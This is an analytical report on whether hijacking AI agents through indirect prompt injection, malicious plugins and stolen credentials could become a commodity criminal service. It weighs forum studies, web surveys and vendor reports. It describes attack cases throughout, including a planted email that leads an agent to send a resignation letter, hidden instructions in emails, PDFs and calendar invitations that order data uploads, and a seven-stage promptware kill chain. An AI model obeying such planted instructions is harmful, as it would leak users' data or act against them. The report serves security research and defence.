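# How attacks on AI agents could become a commodity criminal service

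## What hijacking an AI agent means, and how crime is sold as a service

An AI agent is a language model that can read outside content and act through tools such as email, a web browser, a code terminal or a payment account. Agent hijacking means making someone else's agent act for the attacker. Security researchers have demonstrated it repeatedly since 2023. Whether it becomes a large criminal business depends partly on whether someone sells it as a service, because most people who commit crimes online rent or buy their attacks instead of building them. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and phishing, the theft of logins through fake web pages, both spread largely this way. Hijacking could reach unskilled buyers in the same way, remain limited to a few specialists, or never pay well enough to attract criminals.

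### What an agent can read and do

Definitions of "agent" still vary. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, provisionally describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. A browser agent, for example, views web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists what one such agent may read, including emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. The agent can also take actions such as forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in cloud storage.

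Strangers can write to most of the places on that reading list. A stranger's email reaches the model in the same run of text as the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model responds by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that procedure separates commands from other text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter whose software uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may well do so.

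David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this to an older flaw. SQL is a language for querying databases, and attackers used to type SQL commands into ordinary web forms and have the database run them. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database would not run the entry as a command, and such attacks are now rare on websites. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent repair and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with more authority than some of the people whose words reach it. The sensible precaution is then to limit that authority, because a hijacked agent can do only what its tools allow. This also limits what a criminal could gain from it.

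Developers defend agents by training models to rank a user's instructions above anything in a document and by running classifiers that look for planted commands. Some also restrict the agent's actions, whatever the model's output. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into restricted program code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that a stranger's text cannot silently change the plan. Models on their own do less well. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports a contest in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. That many attempts will expose vulnerabilities in almost any system, so the contest shows only that they exist. It doesn't show how often a single purchased attack would work against a particular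 victim's agent, and a seller would need that rate to be high.

### Three routes to taking one over

Indirect prompt injection hijacks an agent through instructions hidden in content it reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe it in full. Until then, researchers had mostly worried about users who typed hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model fetches web pages or emails, an attacker with no direct access to it can plant text in content it is likely to retrieve. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. The text could be hidden from human readers on a web page, sent by email or embedded in an image. The harms they described included data theft, fraud and messages that spread from one email assistant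 to the next like a worm.

They note that hijacking an AI agent requires less technical skill, less money and less knowledge of the model than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, with almost no knowledge of the model needed. This helps attackers, but it may not help anyone hoping to sell to them, since customers who can easily write their own attack don't need to buy one.

OpenAI has published a harmless example from its own testing, in which an automated attacker looked for ways to mislead the Atlas agent. The attacker puts an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent comes across the planted email while doing this. It treats the instructions as genuine, sends the resignation and never writes the out-of-office reply. The attack works without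 the user clicking on a bad link or giving away a password.

Planted instructions have also been used outside the laboratory, and not only by criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company sent agents prompts requesting local data and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop.

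A malicious plugin leads to the same result. Plugins are add-ons that give an agent new tools or instructions. Some are packaged "skills", and others are servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to data and software. If the user in OpenAI's example had installed a calendar plugin from a dishonest author, the agent would call it to check the holiday dates, and the plugin could return the resignation instruction along with them. Whatever a tool returns goes straight into the model's working text, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so a compromised tool can inject instructions as well as run hostile code. The attacker has to get somebody to install the plugin, but no longer depends on the agent opening the right email.

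An attacker who has stolen the password, key or browser session through which the user commands the agent can simply order the letter, without deceiving the model. Criminals already do something related called LLMjacking, which is the use or resale of someone else's paid access to AI models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes one case in which attackers used their own agent to seize exposed models, then used those models to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. The thief mainly gets computing power that someone else pays for. Access to an agent with an inbox and a payment account is a different product, and a market for stolen model access does not necessarily mean there is a market for hijacked agents.

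The American standards agency NIST uses "agent hijacking" more narrowly, for a type of indirect prompt injection. The wider sense is more useful for a question about markets, because a buyer who wants the contents of an inbox will hardly care whether the seller got in through an email, a plugin or a password.

### Attacks on agents and attacks with agents

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and two reactions to the theft illustrate risks that are often confused. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, warned that AI would soon "turbocharge" hacking on this scale, which is a forecast about criminals who use AI. The security executive Ori Segal, interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, pointed out that the attackers had used one of Binance's own internal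 AI tools to reach two more engineers' computers. Every other step, from the fake recruiter to the reused credentials, was conventional and needed no AI model. Segal thinks most experts have focused on what hackers can do with AI models, and few have considered how hackers could use the AI tools that companies run.

Many forecasts of "AI cybercrime" cover criminals who use models to write phishing emails, find software flaws or run a break-in from start to finish, but leave out attacks on AI systems themselves. Some cases involve both. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that an agent that took over exposed models was built to carry out a full attack without human intervention.

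The two kinds of crime depend on different conditions. Attackers can use an AI tool against any computer, so its sellers have potential customers from the start. A hijacking service has customers only if many people run agents with valuable permissions and those agents stay vulnerable long enough to make the service worth paying for. Growth in AI-assisted crime is therefore poor evidence that anyone will sell hijacked agents.

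### How criminal tools became services

Cybercriminals have long specialized. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and their protectors, with online marketplaces and groups that are effectively firms. In 2021, one of those groups, DarkSide, carried out a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and another, REvil, carried out one on the software firm Kaseya.

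At first, skilled hackers built tools for their own use. Later they sold tools, and less skilled people learned to use them. Much of the trade is now in rented services, and taking part requires almost no skill, according to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers.

The last step happened partly because customers could not get the tools to work. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes what happened with Zeus, a powerful program for stealing banking logins. When Zeus leaked, anybody could get it free, but many who tried it found it too hard to use. Other people began to charge for setting up, configuring and maintaining it, which made a much wider market possible. A published injection may be similar to leaked Zeus. The text is free, but somebody has to direct it at targets, rewrite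 it when developers change their models and collect what comes back.

Collier and colleagues also interviewed people who ran booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic that knock a site or a home connection offline). They searched an archive of cybercrime forums and chat channels as well. Most of what they found was customer service. One operator apologised for a week of outages, promised new servers within 48 hours and added a day to every customer's plan. A customer elsewhere complained that a seller had agreed to a refund after more than a week of downtime, then blocked the person who asked for it.

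*Plug and Prey?*, a study of online anonymous markets, defines the commoditisation of cybercrime as specialised suppliers offering capabilities, services and resources as commodities. Outsourcing of this kind lowers the barriers for newcomers. A commodity criminal service, more exactly, is a criminal capability that sells at a posted price, with support and updates, to buyers who could not build it. Five tests follow for any supposed trade in agent hijacking:

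- The seller posts a price, so that a stranger can see what an attack or a month's access costs.
- Buyers need no technical skill. If they must write or adapt the attack themselves, they have bought a tool.
- Sales repeat. A private deal with one gang does not count, however large.
- The seller keeps the product working, which for agents means new versions when a developer blocks the old one, and answers customers who have trouble.
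- Several sellers compete. Booter customers move quickly to a rival when a service falters.

Booters pass all five tests. An advertisement passes at most the first. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools, but advertisements alone are not enough evidence to call those tools a commodity service yet.

### What lets a crime grow

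*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021), which studies criminals as entrepreneurs, is the most useful guide to why a crime passes the tests. Its framework has six parts: the preconditions (infrastructure that must exist before a crime can start), the barriers a newcomer has to overcome, the routes by which the crime can scale up, the bottlenecks that hold it back, the reasons defenders prove ineffective, and the point of saturation, where growth stops.

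Criminals face these problems without investors, because a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or float on a stock exchange. It has to fund new products from its own profits. The researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a technology start-up "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". An idea that needs years of unpaid development is therefore a bad investment for criminals, even if it would eventually make money.

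Booters are a convenient test of the framework because interviews by Collier and colleagues supply most of the facts. The preconditions were networks of infected computers, plus ordinary services such as PayPal and the chat platform Discord. Barriers to entry were low because a newcomer could resell an established provider's capacity; one operator got 70% of their attack power from other sites. The business scaled because the same machines could serve many customers, and spare capacity could go to someone else. The bottleneck was maintenance, which was tedious and which most operators lacked the skill to automate. A rush of new customers could also cause outages that drove customers away.

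Payment companies, hosting firms and police routinely shut down parts of the business, but operators shared workarounds and found new suppliers. It is harder to tell from the interviews whether the market was saturated. Customers concentrated around a few large providers while small ones came and went, and some operators quit out of boredom, but neither pattern shows a clear limit on demand.

### Three views of what comes next

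The same framework is consistent with three forecasts for agent hijacking. Some think the trade is already forming and that what criminals now advertise will mature into a rented service. Sceptics answer that criminals have little reason to change targets while older methods, such as deceiving people directly, still pay. Others expect hijacked agents to reach buyers through the existing markets for stolen access, where criminals already sell logins and ways into company networks. The trade could then grow large without any recognisable "hijacking service" appearing.

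Much of the disagreement depends on factual questions about how criminal markets work. The first is whether one attack succeeds against many agents, and for how long before developers block it. Sellers of exploit kits, rented software that infected visitors to a web page through flaws in their browsers, had to solve the same problem. The other questions are whether an unskilled buyer can make money from a hijacked agent without being caught or blocked, why the owner of a profitable attack would sell it instead of using it, and how long earlier techniques took to get from demonstration to product. The answers also affect what could stop the trade, because seizures, arrests and payment bans do lasting damage only where sellers depend on something they cannot quickly replace.

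## The view that a trade in agent hijacking is already forming

People who think a hijacking trade is forming point to a sequence of events. Researchers published the first full account of indirect prompt injection in 2023. In December 2025 a security team reported a scam page with hidden instructions meant to fool an AI system that screens advertisements. *Notes from Underground*, by the email-security company Proofpoint, reports that by July 2026 sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools that write such instructions, from about $150 a month. People who hold this view also cite earlier criminal tools, such as Zeus, that passed from skilled users to paying customers. Proofpoint says its research colleagues widely believe that regular attacks are only a matter of time.

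Changing costs give this argument some support. In *AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post, Google says that prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and that a compromised AI system often failed to carry out the malicious action anyway. Agents are now more valuable to hijack because they can do more, and criminals can attack more cheaply by automating their work with agents of their own. Google expects more and better attempts in the near future.

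Attackers have many potential targets. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* cites a count by OX Security, another security firm, of more than 200,000 potentially vulnerable MCP installations in April 2026. Nine of eleven public registries of MCP servers accepted a malicious test server without reviewing it. Sellers could also use an existing market. The security company Rapid7 describes a trade in prompt packs, Telegram bots, stolen AI accounts and software for getting around a model's safety rules, and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) adds AI-powered hacking services to the list. These products are for attacks that use AI, not attacks on agents, but someone with a hijacking tool could sell it on the same forums to the same customers.

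### Attacks with more steps

A prompt injection that is only one planted sentence is too easy to write to be worth buying, but some attacks are now much more elaborate. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has grown into something closer to malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets text in front of the model, then gets the model to do something that its training or developer forbids. Next the attacker has the model find out what data and tools it can reach, and plants instructions in the agent's memory or in documents it regularly reads, so that the attack outlasts the conversation. The attacker can then send the agent new orders, spread the attack to other applications or users, and finally steal data or make a payment.

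Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents involving AI systems in commercial use. At least 21 of the attacks went through four or more stages. Early attacks had three stages, and recent ones have had as many as five. Such attacks take a lot of work to build, which would give an unskilled criminal a reason to buy one. An attack could also reach many victims with little extra effort, because one poisoned page or document can affect every user whose software retrieves it.

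However, the 36 cases mix academic demonstrations with real incidents, and researchers have an incentive to publish increasingly elaborate attacks. The trend is better evidence of what skilled people can do to commercial products than of what criminals are doing. Extra stages also give developers more places to stop an attack. Brodt and colleagues point out that any particular jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) becomes less effective as developers update their models and filters, so a seller of long attacks would have many steps to keep working.

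### Planted instructions on live web pages

Four surveys have looked for hostile or manipulative instructions on the public web. Two used telemetry, the data that a company's security products collect. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used that company's telemetry, and *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) used Forcepoint's. The other two surveys searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google conducted one, and Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang conducted the other, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which is the largest of the four.

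| Survey | How it searched | Cases | What the instructions sought | Did any work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Company telemetry | 12 described, no total given | Irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%), approval by AI content checks (9.5%) | No confirmed success against ad checkers |
| Google | Stock phrases in Common Crawl, then sorting by its Gemini model and by people | No total given | Mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion and deterring AI agents | None reported |
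| Sewani | Four stock phrases in company telemetry | 10 | Payments, file deletion, theft of keys, self-promotion, blocking AI summaries | None shown |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 3,963 phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses and two internet-scanning services, then manual checks | 15,387 on 11,722 pages | Mostly junk output, protection of content and detection of bots | Models obeyed at most 8% of the time in the researchers' own tests |

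The December 2025 scam page that Unit 42 found is the clearest case of a criminal at work. It offered "military glasses" at a fake discount, with invented customer comments, and its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Whoever built it had an obvious motive and a plausible target. Other pages contain instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes or sign up for a paid plan. Sewani also lists the $5,000 page, so the two companies' cases overlap.

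Much of the rest looks like mischief or self-defence. One page contains an instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times, and another contains a request for a poem about corn. A page in Sewani's list includes a request for a secret key but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may well come from a training exercise. The 14.2% that Unit 42 classes as data destruction are less alarming than they sound, because Unit 42 has little view of which instructions succeed and so grades them by what their authors wanted. Google found similar commands to delete a user's files and thought them unlikely to work. It attributed most of what it saw to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research on data theft at scale.

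Sewani, by contrast, takes the appearance of the same wording on several unrelated sites as a sign of "organized tooling" rather than isolated experiments. If that were right, the repeated wording would be the best evidence on the open web that somebody is supplying injections to others.

Khodayari and colleagues also found repeated wording, but their findings don't support the inference that a criminal trade is behind it. In their data, 54 templates account for 95% of cases. The most common, found on 373 websites, instructs the model to return random numbers, apparently to feed junk to programs that copy web content. About 4,100 of the instructions are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 are meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 are meant to steal data. In the Common Crawl portion of the sample, site operators had placed four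 fifths of the instructions themselves. Site owners copying a useful line from each other would produce the same shared wording without a criminal supplier.

The instructions don't work very well, either. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the instructions up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, so that the model could distinguish a heading from a hidden comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Instructions that a criminal wrote for a particular agent would presumably work better than a line about random numbers, but these trials don't show how much better.

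Supporters of the view can fairly reply that these searches may have covered the wrong places. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media, and it contains no inboxes or calendars. Searches for stock phrases also miss any attacker careful enough to avoid them. And the numbers are rising, though from a low base. Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. In the Common Crawl data, Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions of any kind on only about eight pages in a million.

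### What criminals talk about

Forum conversations might reveal plans that a web crawler misses. Bitsight, a threat intelligence company, followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% over those months. Discussion of AI in general rose by 45%, while mentions of phishing fell by 8.5% and ransomware by 49%. At least a third of the forums have opened AI sections.

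Bitsight's team counted keywords using the company's own search tools. Bitsight calls keyword tracking "an imperfect measure", according to Hinton (2026), in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill*. Hinton and Pogorelec both give only percentages, so the 67% rise could have started from a very small number of posts. Bitsight also thinks that police takedowns and a move to closed channels explain part of the fall in ransomware talk. That fall doesn't show that ransomware attacks halved, and the rise in talk about agents deserves the same caution.

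A bigger problem is that the 67% includes both attacks on agents and attacks that use agents. Somebody who mentions MCP may want to plant a malicious server, or may be connecting an agent to hacking tools. Several of the posts that Pogorelec describes are clearly about using agents to attack. One forum member showed an agent finding a flaw in a program and drafting a plan to exploit it. Another used a browser agent to break into a company's account with Notion, an online workspace. The newest listing that Bitsight described, in October 2026, was for an agent that scans other people's computers and runs on stolen AI keys. None of these three examples involves hijacking a victim's agent.

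Forum members have also been studying a more relevant campaign called FakeGit. Its operators set up about 7,600 fraudulent repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub to spread malware, and more than 800 posed as AI skills or MCP servers. So criminals already see people who install agent plugins as worth deceiving. But the malware was SmartLoader, an existing program that infects the computer itself, and the attack could succeed without hijacking an agent.

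Bitsight's headline number looks less dramatic beside its other figures. Jailbreaking remained the biggest AI topic on the forums and grew by roughly three quarters, slightly faster than talk of agents, injection and MCP. TechRadar's *In 2026, cybercrime has reached a point of total convergence* reports that the security company Flashpoint measured a 1,500% surge in illicit discussion of AI. The gap between 45% and 1,500% probably reflects different sources, periods and search terms more than differences between the criminals observed. Bitsight's *AI Man-in-the-Middle* also reports that a search of underground sources for AI-related attack terms returned legitimate research and irrelevant chatter along with real criminal activity.

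A separate Bitsight study covers July 2025 to July 2026 and relies more on reading what people post. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes users who began by copying prompts to make a chatbot say forbidden things and are now more interested in what AI can do during an attack. Stevens illustrates the danger to agents with a demonstration by security researchers, in which an ordinary-looking code repository led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to give an attacker remote control of a programmer's computer. The study is good evidence that criminals are curious about agents, but it doesn't show how many have hijacked one.

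### What sellers advertise

Proofpoint's evidence is more direct, because it concerns products built to attack other people's agents through private channels that web surveys can't cover. The advertised tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for an agent.

The email generator writes the instructions in white text on a white background. The recipient sees an ordinary message, but an assistant that processes the mail also reads a request to upload sensitive files. The PDF looks like a standard non-disclosure agreement but contains an order to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with the PDF because it contains no malicious code. The PDF may not work, though, as Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process text in the part of the file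 where the tool put it.

The calendar tool is the most promising for a criminal. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. Instructions disguised as a meeting agenda tell an agent that summarises the meeting to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. Customers of Tycoon, a phishing service, had already used calendar invitations to deliver links that victims had to click. When an agent reads the calendar, the attack may work without any action by the victim.

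Sellers also plan to put instructions into online advertisements, which would load on web pages the attacker doesn't own. In one sample, the instructions are in an image's description, where a person would rarely look, and tell a visiting agent to collect passwords from files on the user's computer.

Hidden text of this sort can work under favourable conditions. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, reports a laboratory test in which Forcepoint hid text in emails using common methods. Forcepoint set its criteria for success before the test, and the emails hijacked the summariser every time. But the summariser had no safeguards, and a paying customer would want to attack the commercial assistants that people use, whose developers use training and filters to defend against such attacks.

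Proofpoint saw advertisements and samples of what the tools produce, but it reports no sales, victims or success rates. It calls the methods "still experimental" but says they are no longer hypothetical. It adds that most criminals have so far had little incentive to move away from deceiving people.

The offers therefore meet some of the conditions for a commodity service but may not meet others. A stranger can see the price. The tools spare the buyer from writing an injection, but the buyer still has to find someone whose agent reads incoming mail, work out what that agent is allowed to do, get the message past the spam filter and collect whatever comes back. Leaked copies of Zeus left their users with similar work. A monthly fee suggests that the sellers intend to keep their tools up to date, though it may just be the normal way to price software. Proofpoint's findings do not establish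 whether customers renew or whether several sellers compete for them.

A 2026 breach of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users, Pogorelec reports. These records are strong evidence that people paid for a packaged criminal AI tool, but Proofpoint has published only prices and samples for the injection generators.

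## The view that criminals have little reason to change targets

Sceptics aren't surprised that there are advertisements but no sign of customers. Sellers also made large promises about WormGPT and other criminal chatbots, but researchers who later read the forums found a lot of excitement and little practical use. On this view, criminals will mostly ignore AI agents as long as stolen passwords, ready-made scripts and ordinary deception bring in money.

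*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the fullest evidence for this view. It draws on a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The title names two possible futures, a "stand-alone complex" in which AI agents do the work of a whole criminal gang, and "vibercrime", in which coding assistants make some tasks easier while the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

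### Three years of forum threads

The researchers searched the archive for words such as "LLM", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted the threads into topics, and the researchers chose 3,203 to read closely. They took 300 at random from different forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language requests) or hacking in the same style. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

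Forum members used AI mainly for things they already did. They filled spam blogs with generated text, ran fake social media accounts and tried to keep more romance scams going at once. Experienced programmers saved some time, while beginners did better with pre-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no new markets, targets or business models, beyond speculation about stories in the security press. Nobody discussed a practical attack on an organisation's use of language models, apart from minor talk of badly secured websites that AI had helped build.

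They also saw no significant evidence that criminal chatbots had helped their users. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. WormGPT's roughly 19,000 users therefore don't show that it was useful. People will pay for a criminal AI tool that does little for them, so sellers of injection generators could find customers even if those customers hijack very few agents.

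The lack of discussion about agents on the forums carries some weight, because the topic-sorting software needed only ten similar threads to form a topic. None of the 11 AI topics that the researchers identified concerns attacks on other people's AI systems. But the software left many threads unsorted, including 43.7% of those on one forum's AI boards, and it could easily miss a small new subject.

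The close reading is weaker evidence, because four fifths of the threads came from a search for people who write code with AI. Even if one thread in a thousand concerned agent hijacking, a random sample of 600 would contain none more often than not. The 20,000 extra discussions make it less likely that such threads were missed, at least up to the end of 2025.

One post from late 2025 may be a counterexample. Its writer hesitated to use an attack without knowing whether "bots actually process these payloads" or just copy the page and move on. Hughes and colleagues treat this as nervousness about AI-written attacks, but it could also be about instructions planted for AI crawlers.

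### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 closely. From January, forum members took up Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers had. AI "skills" are now in heavy demand, and people both request and advertise them. This might sound like the plugin route to hijacking, but the buyers appear to want skills for their own agents. (A criminal who installs a stranger's skill runs the same risk as anyone else.)

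Fake resale of Claude accounts and upgrades also increased. The victims are other forum members, who pay for access they don't get. Many people also announced that they had finished a software project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Both changes fit the sceptics' view that writing the software was never the hard part.

However, Hughes and colleagues have little evidence from 2026. A language model again picked most of the threads, 548 of the 575, so the evidence is weakest for the months when a trade in injections would have started.

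### Reasons not to switch

Criminals seldom invent attacks. Collier and Clayton (2022) argue in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that new kinds of attack usually come from academics, security professionals or governments, and that most never reach wide criminal use. Their example is Rowhammer, which corrupts data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Phishing kits, meanwhile, had barely changed in 15 years.

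This is only partly reassuring about agent hijacking, because researchers have already invented and published the attack. Collier and Clayton also describe exceptions. When a flaw in widely used software is trivial to exploit, as with Heartbleed in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021, criminals can attack very large numbers of systems within hours. Planted text is similarly easy to write, but its effect is much less predictable because it depends on each agent's model, tools and permissions. A criminal who wants dependable results therefore has good reason to keep using phishing kits.

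The lack of outside investment also discourages experiments. Hughes and colleagues add that new criminal ventures have no protection from predatory competitors, and that legitimate technology jobs draw away skilled people. A seller of injections would have to test them constantly against commercial agents before earning anything. Adapting what already exists is easier. According to ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, most criminals make do with existing AI models because this is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own.

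Hijacking agents would still leave criminals with the kind of tedious work that bored some booter operators into quitting. Hughes and colleagues think administration, including turning stolen money into cash, hinders growth more than programming does.

Collier is an author of both of these sceptical papers, so a check by people outside that group is valuable. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, up to January 2026. Only 0.30% of the 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments contained an AI term. The communities for bank fraud and money laundering had eight such mentions between them. One group of search terms, which included "prompt injection" along with terms for jailbreaks and ways around identity checks, produced only 77 matches.

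Hughes and colleagues advise industry and police not to panic, but they don't rule out a trade in attacks on AI systems. They found no new markets, and suggest this may be because most companies haven't yet managed to automate their work fully with agents. If that changes, they expect new criminal markets to follow. Their disagreement with people who think a trade is already forming is therefore partly about timing.

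### Who gains from alarm

Sceptics also distrust much of the opposing evidence, because security companies supply most of it and sell protection against the threats they describe. Collier and Clayton think the problem goes well beyond those companies, because almost everybody involved in a cybercrime gains by calling it a "sophisticated attack". A company that loses data looks less negligent, and police have an excuse if they fail to catch anyone and get more credit if they succeed.

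In 2015, for example, the British internet provider TalkTalk blamed a breach on very smart criminals whose attacks were growing more sophisticated. The attackers were teenagers using SQL injection, a method that was older than they were, and the regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic precautions. In 2019 a Labour Party official described "sophisticated attacks" on the party's websites, but anyone could buy attacks of that kind for a few pounds. Ian Levy of the National Cyber Security Centre has compared the products of companies that exaggerate the skill of such attackers to "magic amulets".

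In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) make a similar complaint about AI. One of their examples is a report from MIT's Sloan School, which claimed that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked it.

A source with a motive to exaggerate can still be right, so each figure needs checking. The most striking comes from Flashpoint (2026), which found that illicit discussion of AI rose 1,500% in a month, from 362,000 mentions in November 2025 to more than 6 million in December. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, took this as a sign that criminals were moving rapidly from experiments to working malicious systems. The OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident-monitoring site, misreported this rise in discussion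 as a 1,500% surge in "AI-enabled cybercrime".

### What the mention counts measure

Flashpoint's other totals make December 2025 look less like a turning point. Enterprise Security Tech reported an earlier count for the first five months of 2025. Flashpoint (2026) gave a total for the first half of 2026 in August of that year, and Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* (2026) has figures for September and October.

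| Period | Posts or mentions counted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | Over 2.5 million | About 500,000 |
| November 2025 | 362,000 | 362,000 |
| December 2025 | Over 6 million | Over 6 million |
| January to June 2026 | Over 22 million | About 3.7 million |
| September 2026 | 8.8 million | 8.8 million |
| October 2026 | 17.4 million | 17.4 million |

The November 2025 figure was below the average for early 2025, which made the December rise look steeper, and the monthly average then fell by more than a third. These comparisons are shaky because Flashpoint changes its search terms as threats change and relies on automated language analysis. For the first half of 2026, its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) drew on 3.9 petabytes of forum and chat material, more than anyone could read.

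The October total is the easiest to discount, because Telegram advertisements for AI services made up 13.6 million of the 17.4 million posts and account for about 85% of the increase since September. Flashpoint itself warns that sellers repeat the same advertisement in many channels, and that the counts don't represent separate products, people or attacks. A few sellers with automated posting programs could produce a surge.

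A large percentage increase can also start from a small base. On Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues measured a twentyfold rise in AI mentions after ChatGPT's release. That is steeper than Flashpoint's increase, but mentions in the nine communities rose only from 1.4 a month to 29. Raw search results can also mislead. When Dupont and colleagues searched for discussion of AI and its malicious uses, they found 12,707 threads and kept 163 after checking their relevance.

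Like Bitsight's count, Flashpoint's totals don't separate attacks on AI agents from attacks that use AI. Its October report describes one relevant attack, a worm called "testmetest" that planted malicious hooks aimed at AI coding tools such as Claude and Cursor. It affected 42 code repositories belonging to 11 owners. The worm is stronger evidence against the sceptics than the 17 million posts are, although a small outbreak doesn't establish that anyone was selling the method.

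Some security companies are much more cautious. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a volatile market full of hype, rebranded products and scams, but says the demand is real. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers who use AI as a marketing label and forum members who doubt its value. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reports that prompt injection still had only a handful of confirmed victims in May 2026. Darktrace sells defences against email attacks, so it had little commercial reason to understate the problem.

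### What open forums miss

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that they couldn't see invitation-only groups. Proofpoint found injection tools on closed forums and reported them 18 days after the Cambridge data ended. Both could therefore be right about what they observed.

Skilled criminals may be hard to observe anywhere. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a Linux malware framework that analysts first thought a team had spent months building. One developer had built it with an AI coding tool and had a working version within about a week. Check Point's researchers discovered this only because the developer's poor security exposed internal files. They conclude that the most capable people leave far fewer traces in open forums. Sophos also thinks that some criminals may be experimenting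 quietly without joining the discussion.

But this reply is better at explaining how skilled attackers could escape notice than how a commodity trade could. An attacker who keeps an injection secret may do a lot of damage with it but can't sell it to strangers. Hughes and colleagues argue that if criminals had found something useful, other people would normally start selling tools, adaptations or services based on it, and some of that activity would reach the open forums.

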